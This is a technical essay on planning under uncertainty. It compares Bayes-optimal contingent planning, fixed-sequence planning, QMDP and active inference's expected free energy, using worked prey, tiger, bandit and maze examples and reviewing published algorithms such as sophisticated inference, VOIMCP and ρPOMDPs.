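A predator that judged each look as if it were the last would stop once its belief in one burrow reached 0.9, for an expected reward of 7. With no deadline, the Bayes-optimal predator keeps looking until reports for one burrow outnumber those for the other by two. This takes about 2.4 looks on average, and it then strikes the correct burrow 98.8% of the time. It follows this rule whether or not it can wait, whereas QMDP follows it only when waiting is not an option. If the reports were uninformative, the Bayes-optimal predator would strike at once, but QMDP would look forever.

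In the tiger problem, the best policy depends on how many decisions remain. Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent with one decision left should listen unless it is at least 90% sure which door is safe, although it can no longer use what it hears. It should listen because listening has a reward of −1, while opening a door at random has an average reward of −45. With two decisions left, listening first is at least as good as opening a door, whatever the agent believes, because opening a door moves the tiger to a random side and leaves the agent with nothing useful to do on its last turn. The agent should also listen first with three decisions left, but with four or more the optimal policy again opens a door at some beliefs. An observer who saw only that the agent listened could not tell whether it was seeking information or avoiding a worse action.

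The computation needed for an exact solution grows quickly. With three decisions left in the prey problem, the planner can follow each of the two reports with any of the three useful two-decision plans, which gives nine ways to continue after a look. Three of the nine are best at some belief, and the planner can discard the rest. With 10 possible observations and 100 useful plans for the remaining steps, each first action would have 100¹⁰ combinations. Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm avoids generating them all, but the number of useful plans can still grow very large.

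A finished policy can be much easier to carry out than to find. During the hunt, the predator only needs to remember which burrow is ahead in the reports and by how many, so it does not have to compute probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues extract controllers of this kind automatically from the solution to the tiger problem.

### Unknown rules as hidden states

In a POMDP the agent is unsure of the state but knows the rules, including how likely each action is to succeed and how accurate each observation is. Monahan separates this from Bayesian control, where the rules themselves may be unknown. Bayes-adaptive planning combines the two by treating each unknown rule as a further part of the hidden state that never changes. Suppose the predator does not know whether its eyes are 90% reliable or no better than chance, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The hidden state now has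 four possible values, one for each combination of burrow and eyesight. After two reports that agree, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.80 that the prey is in the reported burrow and 0.62 that the predator's eyes are good. Two reports that disagree lower the second probability to 0.26. The same Bellman equation applies, and an action can be worth taking for what the agent learns about the rules, provided that the agent has enough time left to use what it learns. The equation is hard to compute because a realistic environment may have thousands of unknown probabilities, each with a continuous range.

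### Bellman's equation and functionals of beliefs

The Bayes-optimal value V(b) is a functional of beliefs that also satisfies Bellman's equation. Friston and colleagues' contrast between value functions and functionals of beliefs therefore holds for value functions over hidden states, but it does not distinguish active inference from Bellman's method itself.

Assigning values to beliefs does not by itself justify a search. The average of the known-state values is also a functional of beliefs, and in the prey problem it equals 10 at every belief. Because it is linear, its average after an observation always equals its value before, so by this measure looking can only lower the expected reward. The Bayes-optimal value is curved because the predator will choose its strike after the report arrives. Reward can therefore justify the search without a separate term for information, as long as the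 planner accounts for that later choice.

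## Planning a fixed sequence or planning for each observation

Looking was worth 7 to the predator because it could choose a burrow after the report arrived. If it had to choose in advance, looking would be a waste of effort, even with the same beliefs and rewards. Whether searching seems worthwhile therefore depends on the kind of plan the agent considers as well as on what it values.

### Two ways to predict a belief

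An open-loop planner works out how each action will change the world but makes no allowance for what the agent will see. Its belief update is the prediction step of Bayes' rule alone:

$$b^{a}(s') = \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

A closed-loop planner applies the whole rule, which gives a separate belief b^{a,o} for each observation o that might follow.

For the predator at even odds, the open-loop belief after a look is still 0.5, because the prey has not moved. The closed-loop belief is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The open-loop belief is the average of these two, but the predator will never hold it after a single look.

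With the closed-loop update, the value function is the Bayes-optimal one. Laouar and colleagues write the open-loop value function as

$$V^{OL}_t(b) = \max_a \big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma V^{OL}_{t-1}(b^{a})\big].$$

With two decisions left in the prey problem, striking at once is worth 0, "wait, then strike left" is worth −0.5, and "look, then strike left" is worth −1. The best fixed sequence is worth 0 and the best contingent plan is worth 7. The difference of 7 is the value of information. A longer fixed sequence is no better, since every look or wait before the strike lowers its total.

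An agent can plan open-loop and still learn from what it sees. Wei analyses an agent that updates its belief after each real observation but always plans as if no more observations will come. In the prey problem this agent strikes immediately, so it never gets a report. If the prey happened to make a noise as reliable as a look, the agent would update its belief to 0.9 and strike for an expected reward of 8. It makes full use of information it happens to receive, but it doesn't give up any reward to obtain more.

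Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, also point out that running a fixed-sequence planner again after each observation does not change how it scored the first action. In their example, an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage on a short route. A fixed-sequence planner scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and both may look worse than a long safe detour. A closed-loop planner can score "enter, then take whichever passage is open", which makes entering more attractive.

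An open-loop planner may still gather information by accident. In the tiger problem, it listens because opening a door at random is worse. When it replans, it uses what it has heard, and it opens a door once it is more than 90% sure which one is safe. QMDP arrives at the same threshold by assuming that the agent is about to learn everything, whereas the open-loop planner assumes that the agent will learn nothing. In the prey problem, these assumptions lead QMDP to wait forever and the open-loop planner to strike immediately, and both are mistakes.

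### The three-armed bandit

Friston and colleagues introduce sophisticated inference with the example of a gambling game. One of two outer arms increases the player's winnings and the other reduces them, but the player does not know which is which. A central arm leaves the winnings unchanged and reveals which outer arm pays. A player who chooses one outer arm cannot switch to the other. Friston and colleagues say that the game confounds agents whose choices follow Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff.

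Suppose that each pull of the paying arm earns 1, each pull of the other loses 1, and the player has two moves.

| Plan | Left arm pays | Right arm pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Right, right | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Centre, left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Centre, right | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre, centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre, then the arm it reveals | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Friston and colleagues are right about fixed sequences, which all average 0. The last plan, which is not a fixed sequence, earns 1 whichever arm has the reward. With ten moves it would earn 9, while every fixed sequence would still average 0.

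Bayesian decision theory allows an agent to choose after the evidence arrives instead of committing to a fixed sequence, as in Good's theorem and Howard's clairvoyant. In the game, an agent that maximises expected reward over plans with an action for each possible observation pulls the central arm first. Agents that score fixed sequences by reward alone fail, but they are a much narrower class than Bayesian agents.

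Adding a reward for information does help an agent in that class. All the fixed sequences tie on expected payoff, and the central arm provides 0.693 nats of information, so even a tiny bonus for information breaks the tie in its favour. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that chooses the central arm in this way does not necessarily do so for the sake of later rewards. Their sophisticated agent also works out what it would believe after each answer and what it would do next.

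### How sophisticated inference scores an action

The recursion assigns an expected free energy G to taking action u at time τ after outcome o. Lower scores are better.

$$G(o_\tau,u_\tau) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(s_{\tau+1} \mid u_{\le\tau}) - \ln P(s_{\tau+1})\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(o_{\tau+1} \mid s_{\tau+1})\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[G(o_{\tau+1},u_{\tau+1})\big]}_{\text{later actions}}$$

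Q stands for the agent's predictions, and P(s) for its preferred distribution over states. The risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted distribution over states from the preferred one, so it is low when the agent expects to end up in the states it prefers.

The ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the next observation even if the agent knew the state. It is 0.325 nats for a report that is 90% reliable and 0.693 nats for one no better than a coin toss. Minimising this term favours states that produce clear observations.

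The final term makes the plan closed-loop. For each outcome that might follow, the agent updates its belief, scores every action it could take next, and averages the scores. It repeats this at each later step until it reaches its planning horizon. The average runs over outcomes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and over the agent's own next actions, weighted by how likely it is to choose them. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, write the probability of an action as

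$$Q(u_\tau \mid o_\tau) = \frac{\exp[-G(o_\tau,u_\tau)]}{\sum_{u}\exp[-G(o_\tau,u)]}.$$

The version in *Sophisticated Inference* omits the minus sign, which would make the worst actions the most likely.

One difference from Bellman's equation is that the planner averages over the actions it might take later, whereas Bellman's equation assumes that the agent will take the best action at each later step. If two actions differ in score by 4 nats, the planner expects to take the better one 98% of the time, and if they differ by 1 nat, 73% of the time. It therefore accounts for the chance that it will later choose a worse action, which matters more when the scores are close. Multiplying all the scores by a large number before taking exponentials concentrates the probability on the best action, and in the limit the average becomes the best score, as in Bellman's equation.

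Both forms of active inference reward information gain, but Wei argues that the bonus plays a different role in each. In the standard form, it can make up for some of the foresight that a fixed-sequence planner lacks. A contingent planner already counts the expected reward from using an observation, so the bonus rewards information beyond its practical value.

### The T-maze simulations

Friston and colleagues tested the recursion by turning the gambling game into a maze for a simulated rat. One upper arm of the maze contained a reward and the other a punishment, such as a foot shock. The lower arm contained a cue that correctly indicated which was which 95% of the time. The rat started in the centre and made two moves in each of 32 trials. A reward had a cost of −2 nats and a punishment a cost of 2 nats. After the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left, and the rat carried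 what it learned from each trial to the next. A good planner should consult the cue at first and later go straight to the left arm.

The second version of the experiment gave the cue itself a cost of 1.

| Planner | Neutral cue | Aversive cue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy, two moves ahead | Visits the cue, then switches to the left arm at trial 16 | Still visits the cue, and switches at trial 12 |
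| Expected free energy, one move ahead | Visits the cue less confidently, and switches at trial 10 | Stays in the centre throughout |
| Reward only, one move ahead | Finds the centre and the cue equally attractive, and learns only when it happens to visit the cue | No result given |

With the neutral cue, the one-move planner stopped exploring earlier than the two-move planner, which Friston and colleagues acknowledge looks paradoxical. Planning further ahead helps when the cue is aversive. Learning which of two arms holds the reward is worth at most 0.693 nats, less than the aversive cue's penalty of 1, so a rat that looks one move ahead scores visiting the cue below staying put. A rat that looks two moves ahead also counts the reward it can collect afterwards.

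The experiment varies how far the rat looks ahead but does not separately vary whether its plan is contingent. A one-move plan has no second action that could depend on the cue. The simulations include neither a two-move planner with a fixed sequence nor a two-move contingent planner whose only objective is reward, though the behaviour of the second is easy to calculate.

At even odds, going straight to an arm and staying in the centre both have an expected reward of 0. Visiting the cue and then going where it points has an expected reward of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8, or 0.8 if visiting the cue subtracts 1 from the reward. The reward-only rat therefore visits the cue in both versions of the experiment, without any bonus for information.

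It would also stop visiting the cue as it learned. Let p be the rat's probability that the reward is on the left. Suppose that a rat entering an arm on its first move collects the outcome on both moves. Going straight to the left arm is worth 8p − 4, which exceeds 1.8 once p is above 0.725. With the aversive cue, the threshold falls to 0.6. If the outcome counts only once, the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.7. In either case the rat explores first and exploits later, and it switches at lower confidence when the cue is aversive. The sophisticated rat behaved the same way, so this pattern doesn't show that the rat values information for its own sake.

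### Deeper plans in a grid maze

Friston and colleagues tested whether the method could handle deeper planning by placing the rat in an 8 × 8 maze. Squares that delivered a mild shock had a cost of 1, and safe squares had a cost of −1. The rat preferred to be near a target in the centre, and at each move it could take one step or stay put. In the first simulation, it knew its position and the location of every shock.

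With a planning horizon of one or three moves, the rat got stuck behind a barrier of shock squares close to the target, because every short excursion scored worse than staying put. With a horizon of four, it moved away from the target, went round the barrier, and completed the shortest path in eight moves. Since nothing was hidden, this tests planning depth rather than the search for information. Backward induction over states would find the same path.

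The horizon of four also depends on how the designer expresses the rat's preferences. Paul and colleagues point out that a planner can succeed without planning the whole route if the rat's preference increases steadily towards the target. If the rat preferred only the target square and was indifferent among the others, it would need to plan all eight moves.

In another simulation the rat did not know where the shocks were and had no preference about its location. When it minimised expected free energy, it explored nearly every square in 64 moves. A rat that minimised only expected cost moved once, returned to its starting square, and stayed there. Here the bonus produces exploration that reward alone would not, even with contingent planning, because a rat that is already safe and has nowhere to go cannot earn more reward by finding out where the shocks are.

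When Friston and colleagues restored the preference for the centre, the rat learned enough in four visits of eight moves each to plan the shortest path. It explored only the part of the maze around its route. They did not compare the rat with a reward-only planner that anticipates what it will learn, so the simulation does not show how much of this exploration required the bonus.

### Separating the bonus from the contingent plan

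Nuijten and de Vries designed a test that varies the bonus and the form of the plan separately. Their Reactivity Maze has five locations in a ring, a safe location that the agent cannot leave, and a cue. A hidden context determines which of two locations in the ring is the goal. A setting from 0 to 4 controls how reliably the agent can move. At 4 every move succeeds, and at lower settings the agent is likely to fall into the safe location.

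The cue reveals the context, but the agent's next action takes it to a random location in the ring. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it is at the correct goal with the knob at 4, −1 if it is elsewhere in the ring with the knob at 4, 0.33 if it is in the safe location, and −0.33 otherwise.

The agents planned three steps ahead and replanned after every real observation. Each method ran for 100 episodes.

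| Method | Information bonus | Later actions can depend on later states | Visited the cue | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |
| Joint inference over states and actions, with bonus | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| The same objective, with actions independent of states | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
| Expected free energy over fixed sequences | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |
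| Joint inference, without bonus | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |

The third method shows that information is worth little to an agent that does not plan to use it. It visited the cue in every episode but almost never reached the goal. A short calculation suggests why replanning did not help. After the cue, a fixed sequence takes the agent to a random location and then moves it by a fixed amount, so it has a one in five chance of ending at the goal. The expected reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, compared with 0.33 for the safe location. The agent therefore has reason to turn the knob down and settle for the safe location, even though it would know where to go once it saw where it had landed.

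Nuijten and de Vries conclude that an agent needs both ingredients, since the methods without a bonus never visited the cue. A second reward-only method, with a simpler objective, always retreated to the safe location. But these results don't show that reward alone is insufficient. Without the cue, the agent cannot tell which goal is correct, so it can expect a reward of at most 0.33, while sophisticated inference earned 0.927 on average. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected reward, so it must visit the cue too.

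The reward-only methods missed this because their formula makes each later action depend on the hidden context as well as the agent's location. Nuijten and de Vries intend this dependence to represent what the agent might learn from the cue, but the formula includes it even if the agent never visits the cue. As with QMDP, the plan uses information about the hidden state that the agent has not had to gather, so visiting the cue has no practical value. The bonus corrected for this in the successful version. Like the T-maze experiment, this one did not include a contingent planner that maximizes only reward and has to learn the context from observations.

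### The cost of branching

Researchers often use fixed sequences because contingent plans take far more computation. With |A| actions, there are |A|^d fixed sequences of length d. If each action has |O| possible observations, a contingent planner has to consider (|A| × |O|)^d histories. With four actions and two observations, ten steps give about one million fixed sequences and about one billion histories.

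For a more extreme example with 8 actions, 100 hidden states and 15 steps, Paul and colleagues estimate that standard active inference needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations and an unpruned sophisticated search needs about 3.5 × 10⁴³. In their calculation, the sophisticated search branches on states.

Even fixed sequences soon become too many to list. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) replaces the full list with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures. It repeatedly picks a branch that has done well or has had few visits, extends it, estimates what follows, and passes the estimate back up the tree. The memory needed depends on how many times the planner extends the tree, not on the number of possible sequences. The paper relates standard active inference to passing expected free energy forward along each branch, and sophisticated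 inference to passing it back from later decisions to earlier ones.

Friston and colleagues limit the computation by pruning. Their planner stops following an outcome if its predicted probability falls below 1/16, and it drops an action if the action's score gives the agent less than a 1/16 chance of taking it. In the 8 × 8 maze, a horizon of four gives about 10 billion possible paths. The planner usually evaluated several hundred of them, in a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer.

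Pruning can remove the best plan, and Paul and colleagues warn that the agent may miss preferred outcomes deeper in the tree. Suppose a look in the prey problem had a penalty of 4 instead of 1. Looking and then striking would still be worth 4, compared with 0 for an immediate strike. But if one unit of reward equals one nat, a planner that judged each action by its immediate score before searching further would give the look a probability of about 1% at most and drop it. Dropping unlikely outcomes is also risky, because an outcome with a 5% chance falls below the threshold however bad it is.

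Paul and colleagues propose working backwards from the horizon instead, using a table with one score for each time, observation and action. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, states and actions. However, the table uses only the latest observation, which is a weakness when the history matters. A predator whose last two reports were both "left" and one whose reports were "right" and then "left" would look up the same entry, although the first should be 98.8% sure of the left burrow and the second only 50% sure.

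### Branching only where observations matter

To decide when to ignore observations, Laouar and colleagues have their planner calculate two values at each belief. One ignores the next observation and the other allows for it, and both use the same adaptive method from the following step onwards. With these values written as V̂^OL and V̂^CL, the planner ignores the observation if

$$\hat V^{OL}_d(b) \ge \hat V^{CL}_d(b) - \kappa\,\big|\hat V^{CL}_d(b)\big|.$$

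The parameter κ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. In the prey problem with two decisions left, the values at even odds are 0 and 7, so the planner branches for any κ below 1. At a belief of 0.9 with three decisions left, the values are 8 and 8.26, a gap of about 3%. A planner with κ = 0.01 branches there and looks again, while one with κ = 0.05 strikes. When the problem starts with four decisions left, the planner with κ = 0.05 has an expected reward of 7 instead of 7.26.

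A larger tolerance can also cause delay. With κ = 0.1 and three decisions left at even odds, the predator can wait one step and still look and strike afterwards, for a value of 6.5. This is within 10% of 7, so the rule allows the wasted move.

Small losses of this kind can add up over many steps. Laouar and colleagues prove that the difference between the adaptive value and the optimal one is at most

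$$\kappa\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma},$$

where R_max is the largest possible size of a single reward. No value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), so each step loses at most κ times that amount, and the last factor adds up the discounted losses over d steps. The bound is loose. For rewards between −10 and 10, a discount factor of 0.95, 20 steps and κ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 25.7, more than twice the largest single reward. Without discounting, as in the prey problem, the formula gives no finite limit.

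Calculating both values exactly at every belief would use up the computation the method is meant to save, so Laouar and colleagues build the choice into a tree search called value-of-information Monte Carlo planning, or VOIMCP. The search has two versions of each action, one followed by the usual observations and the other by a single blank observation. When choosing which branch to explore, it reduces the estimated value of the observing version by the fraction κ. In the worst case the duplicate actions make the tree larger, but each blank observation replaces a set of branches with one. With a fixed κ the estimates converge to the adaptive value, and if κ shrinks at a suitable rate as the search continues, they converge to the optimal value.

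The benchmarks were three simulated tasks with large observation spaces. In one, the agent tracked a moving target on a 10 × 10 grid. In another, a robot collected valuable rocks and avoided bad ones, using a noisy sensor to tell them apart. In the third, Laser Tag, a robot chased a target around obstacles with distance sensors that could return about 1.5 million different readings. Laouar and colleagues gave each planner between 100 and 1,000 simulations per search and averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

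VOIMCP earned the highest average reward on all three tasks. It also searched deeper than PO-UCT, the standard tree search it modifies. The results varied little with κ, and VOIMCP consistently outperformed the other methods for values from 0.01 to 0.2. Reducing κ during the search brought further gains of up to about 2.5% to 4%, depending on the task.

A purely open-loop planner beat PO-UCT on the rock-collecting task. The theorem that planning with observations is never worse assumes exact calculation, but PO-UCT had only a few hundred simulations. It divided them among so many possible observations that it could not look far ahead. The open-loop planner searched deeply and still updated its belief after each real observation. A planner with too little computing time can therefore behave worse under the better definition of a good plan.

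Laouar and colleagues report that the weakest competitor on all three tasks was a planner with a bonus for actions whose observations have high entropy. They explain that such observations may have nothing to do with the reward. The bonus is also a cruder measure than information gain, because a sensor that produces pure noise has high entropy but zero information gain.

VOIMCP may keep choosing the versions of actions that ignore observations, even when observations are very valuable, if its early simulations fail to reveal that value. Laouar and colleagues expect the method to work best where the number of possible histories is the main obstacle to finding a good plan.

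## Adding information gain to the objective

At even odds, a planner that scores fixed sequences by reward alone gives looking a score of −1, because it counts the penalty but not the later use of the report. Active inference also scores the information itself, using expected free energy, which resembles a quantity that statisticians minimise when they fit a belief to data.

### Expected free energy and its two forms

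The statisticians' quantity is variational free energy. For an observation o that has already arrived and a belief Q(s) about the hidden state, it is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)] = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ln P(o \mid s)]}_{\text{accuracy}},$$

where P is the agent's model of states and observations. F is lowest when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior, and it then equals −ln P(o), the surprisal of the observation. For a predator that starts at even odds and receives a report of "left", the surprisal is 0.693 nats. If the predator updates its belief to 0.9, the complexity is 0.368 and the accuracy is −0.325, so F is 0.693. If it ignores the report and stays at 0.5, F is 1.204. An agent that cannot compute the posterior exactly can therefore approximate it by searching for a belief that makes F small.

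Expected free energy applies a similar formula to observations that have not yet arrived. It averages over the observations the agent predicts under a plan π, and it replaces the agent's model with a biased one, P̃, in which preferred outcomes are likely:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde{P}(o,s)\big].$$

Two common forms of G come from two ways of splitting P̃(o,s) into factors. If the modeller states preferences about outcomes, the usual choice is P̃(o)Q(s | o, π). This assumes that the agent's approximate posterior is close to the true one, as Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) point out in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* The result is

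$$G(\pi) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}[\ln \tilde{P}(o)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\, D_{KL}[Q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)].$$

Lower scores are better, so the agent seeks high expected log preference and high information gain. The objective reduces to ordinary expected utility without the information term, and to a criterion for choosing informative experiments without the preferences.

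In the prey problem, log preference can represent reward, with one unit of reward equal to one nat. Catching the prey earns 20 more than missing it, so the preferred distribution makes a catch e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as a miss. The first look then has a reward of −1 and an information gain of 0.368, for a total score of −0.632, where higher is better.

The probabilities in P̃ must add up to 1, which shifts every log preference by the same constant. The shift makes no difference when all plans have the same length, but the predator chooses when to strike, so a constant added at every step would change how attractive a long hunt looked. Wei assumes that the constant is zero. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) avoids the problem by putting the rewards into the formula directly.

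The other common form is risk plus ambiguity. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the entropy they would still have if the agent knew the state. Substituting this into the formula above gives

$$G(\pi) \approx D_{KL}[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(o)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\,H[P(o \mid s)].$$

This rearrangement needs no further approximation. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that the information term is still present, split between risk and ambiguity. The table compares looking with waiting at even odds, leaving out the penalties. Waiting always produces a blank observation, and the predator is indifferent between a blank, "left" and "right".

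| Term, in nats | Wait | Look |
|---|---|---|
| Minus expected log preference | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.368 |
| G as preference plus information | 1.099 | 0.731 |
| Risk over outcomes | 1.099 | 0.405 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.325 |
| G as risk plus ambiguity | 1.099 | 0.731 |

Looking is better than waiting by 0.368 nats in both forms, even though it is more ambiguous, so a predator that minimised only ambiguity would wait.

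The recursion in sophisticated inference has the same ambiguity term but measures risk over hidden states, because it splits the biased model into P(o | s)P̃(s). Friston and colleagues show that risk over states equals risk over outcomes plus the average divergence of the agent's posterior from the posterior under the biased model. They move between the two versions by assuming this divergence is small. It is zero if the observation reveals the state exactly or if the agent already expects the distribution over states that it prefers, but it is usually positive.

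Using state preferences can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the predator has no preference about which burrow the prey is in. Looking and waiting both leave the prey where it is, so they have the same risk, and waiting scores better because its blank observation has no ambiguity. If the modeller describes waiting as producing a random report, its ambiguity is 0.693 nats and looking scores better by 0.368 nats. A blank and a random report are equally uninformative to the predator, but the modeller's choice between them determines which action scores better. With equal preferences for the three outcomes, the preference-plus-information form favours looking by 0.368 nats under either description.

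When an agent is also unsure of the rules of its world, Friston and colleagues divide information gain into salience, which concerns hidden states, and novelty, which concerns the model's parameters. Suppose the predator thinks its eyes are equally likely to be 90% reliable or no better than chance. Its first look then has a salience of 0.082 nats and a novelty of 0.102 nats. A single report cannot change the predator's belief about its eyes, but the novelty is still positive because it measures how much the predator would learn about them from the report if it also knew where the prey was.

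### Belief-dependent rewards

POMDP researchers had already found a way to reward knowledge directly. In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the state and the action. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) argue in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* that this is too restrictive for some tasks. For example, an agent that must locate a hidden object can succeed without seeing it, by checking every location but one. A reward for being in a particular state can't describe that success. They therefore let the designer choose any reward function ρ(b, a) of the belief and the action, and call the resulting problem a ρPOMDP.

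They consider the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a well-defined problem never needs a reward for information. Medical diagnosis fits the objection, since a designer can reward a correct final diagnosis and let the planner work out which tests to order. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. A surveillance system may have to report what it finds to someone else, and its designer may not know in advance how the findings will be used. Then there is no later reward from which to calculate the value of information.

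Cooper and Velasquez prove an exact connection with active inference for problems like the prey problem, in which the hidden state stays fixed and the agent observes as often as it likes before committing itself. Over a finite horizon without discounting, minimising the recursive form of expected free energy, G, gives the same policy as solving a ρPOMDP whose belief-dependent reward is information gain for each observation and zero for the final commitment. The proof amounts to reversing the sign of G, which turns the recursion into Bellman's equation over beliefs with one more reward term.

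This extra term has a different shape from the convex rewards that Araya-López and colleagues concentrate on. Those rewards, such as negative entropy, are high when the agent's belief is confident. Information gain rewards learning, and an agent has most to learn when it is unsure. The values below are in nats, with a constant added to negative entropy so that it starts at zero.

| Probability that the prey is on the left | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
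|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy of the current belief | 0 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| Information gain from one look | 0.368 | 0.146 | 0 |

Negative entropy is a convex function of the belief. Wei proves that information gain is concave in general, because it is the entropy of the predicted observation, which is concave in the belief, minus the ambiguity, which is linear. Wei warns that the chance to learn more may distract an agent rewarded for information gain from its task.

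The difference in shape matters to standard solvers, which represent a value function as the highest of several straight lines. Araya-López and colleagues prove that a convex ρ keeps the value function convex. A solver can then replace ρ with tangent lines, which never rise above a convex curve. The approximation is good if the tangents are close enough together, but negative entropy is harder to approximate near certainty, where its slope is infinite. For example, a tangent drawn at a belief of 0.9 gives −0.105 at certainty, where the correct value is 0. For negative entropy and many other convex rewards, Araya-López and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks as the solver adds tangents. Adding tangents also increases computation, because it multiplies the number of candidate plans.

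Tangents to a concave curve lie on or above it, so taking the highest of them overstates the reward, and adding more tangents does not help. Cooper and Velasquez say that the structural results for ρPOMDPs carry over if the reward meets the relevant conditions, but one of these is convexity, and information gain is not convex. One alternative is tree search, which calculates the reward only at the beliefs it reaches. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) adapts tree search to ρPOMDPs and proves that one of its algorithms converges. For problems like the prey problem, there is also a simple way to make the rewards convex again.

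### Why the information gains add up to one final bonus

Let b₀ be the belief at the start, b₁ the belief after one look, and so on. If the prey stays put, the belief before each look is the same as the belief after the previous one. The expected information gain from look t + 1 is then the expected value of H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}). When the agent adds the gains from T looks, every intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

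$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big] = H(b_0) - \mathbb{E}[H(b_T)].$$

This is called a telescoping sum. Starting from even odds, two looks yield 0.368 + 0.146 = 0.514 nats, which is the initial entropy of 0.693 minus the expected final entropy of 0.179. The same equality holds when the predator decides after each report whether to look again, as long as it eventually stops.

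The initial entropy is the same for every plan, so only the expected final entropy can affect the choice. The information term is therefore a bonus for ending with low uncertainty, regardless of how many looks the predator takes. In the prey problem, the total information gain is at most 0.693 nats, which is less than the penalty for a single look.

A solver can use this result to remove the concave term by giving no reward for information during the search and subtracting H(b) from the reward for a strike. The policy does not change, because the two versions differ by the entropy of the current belief, whatever the predator does next. The reward for a strike is now a linear function of the belief minus the belief's entropy. This reward is convex, so the methods of Araya-López and colleagues apply.

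Both conditions matter. With discounting, the agent also benefits from becoming certain sooner. If the hidden state changes, new uncertainty can keep replacing the uncertainty the agent resolves. Suppose the prey moved to a random burrow just before each look, and a look had a penalty of only 0.3. Every look would yield 0.368 nats, for a net score of 0.068. A predator with no deadline could keep looking forever to add to its score, and would never strike, even though a strike after any report would earn 8 on average.

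The fixed-sequence form of active inference can make a similar mistake when the prey does not move. Wei's version scores each time step separately, using a belief that is not updated on earlier observations. The predicted belief stays at 0.5, so a plan with ten looks scores 3.68 nats of information, though only 0.693 nats can be learned. The sum telescopes only if the planner computes what the agent would believe after each report.

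### Four agents on the prey problem

We can now vary the objective and the plan separately. The four agents below have even odds and two decisions left. Following Cooper and Velasquez, the two that reward information count it for looks but not for strikes.

| Objective | Plan | Strike now | Wait first | Look first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Fixed sequence | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Strike |
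| Reward plus information | Fixed sequence | 0 | −0.5 | −0.63 | Strike |
| Reward only | Contingent | 0 | −0.5 | 7 | Look |
| Reward plus information | Contingent | 0 | −0.5 | 7.37 | Look |

Allowing the strike to depend on the report adds 8 to the score for looking, and rewarding information adds 0.37. The fixed-sequence agent strikes even with the bonus, and it rates looking below waiting. The contingent agent would look even without the bonus, which changes its choice only at beliefs where looking and striking are nearly tied. With two decisions left, the bonus widens the range in which looking is best from 0.15–0.85 to about 0.14–0.86.

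The bonus did change the choice in the three-armed bandit, because every fixed sequence had the same expected payoff. It would also change the choice here if the penalty for looking were below 0.368. With a penalty of 0.3, for example, the fixed-sequence agent would look, even though it would not predict that looking would increase its reward. It would then update its belief to 0.9, replan and strike the reported burrow, for an average reward of 7.7.

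Leaving strikes out of the information term is a modelling decision, since a strike also shows the predator where the prey was. At even odds, a strike provides 0.693 nats, more than a look does. If strikes count, every plan that ends in a strike ends in certainty, so by the telescoping result each plan receives the same total of 0.693. An immediate strike then scores 0.693 and the contingent plan to look first scores 7.693, a difference of 7, the same as for reward alone. The information term can therefore affect the contingent agent's choice between such plans only if the modeller leaves out what the last action reveals.

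### The dispute over where the objective comes from

In a ρPOMDP, the designer decides whether to reward certainty. Friston and colleagues make a stronger claim, that expected free energy follows from first principles. According to Wei, the attempts to justify it are conjectures, and the most widely accepted reason for using it is still its intuitive appeal and its resemblance to variational free energy.

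Friston and colleagues give two derivations. The first starts from the theory of optimal Bayesian design, which ranks experiments by how much one can expect to learn from them. The second, which they think is probably more fundamental, uses a fluctuation theorem from statistical physics and assumes that the agent is part of a system at nonequilibrium steady state. Such a system exchanges energy with its surroundings but keeps returning to a characteristic range of states, as an animal does when it maintains its body temperature. The long-run distribution over those states takes the place of the agent's preferences.

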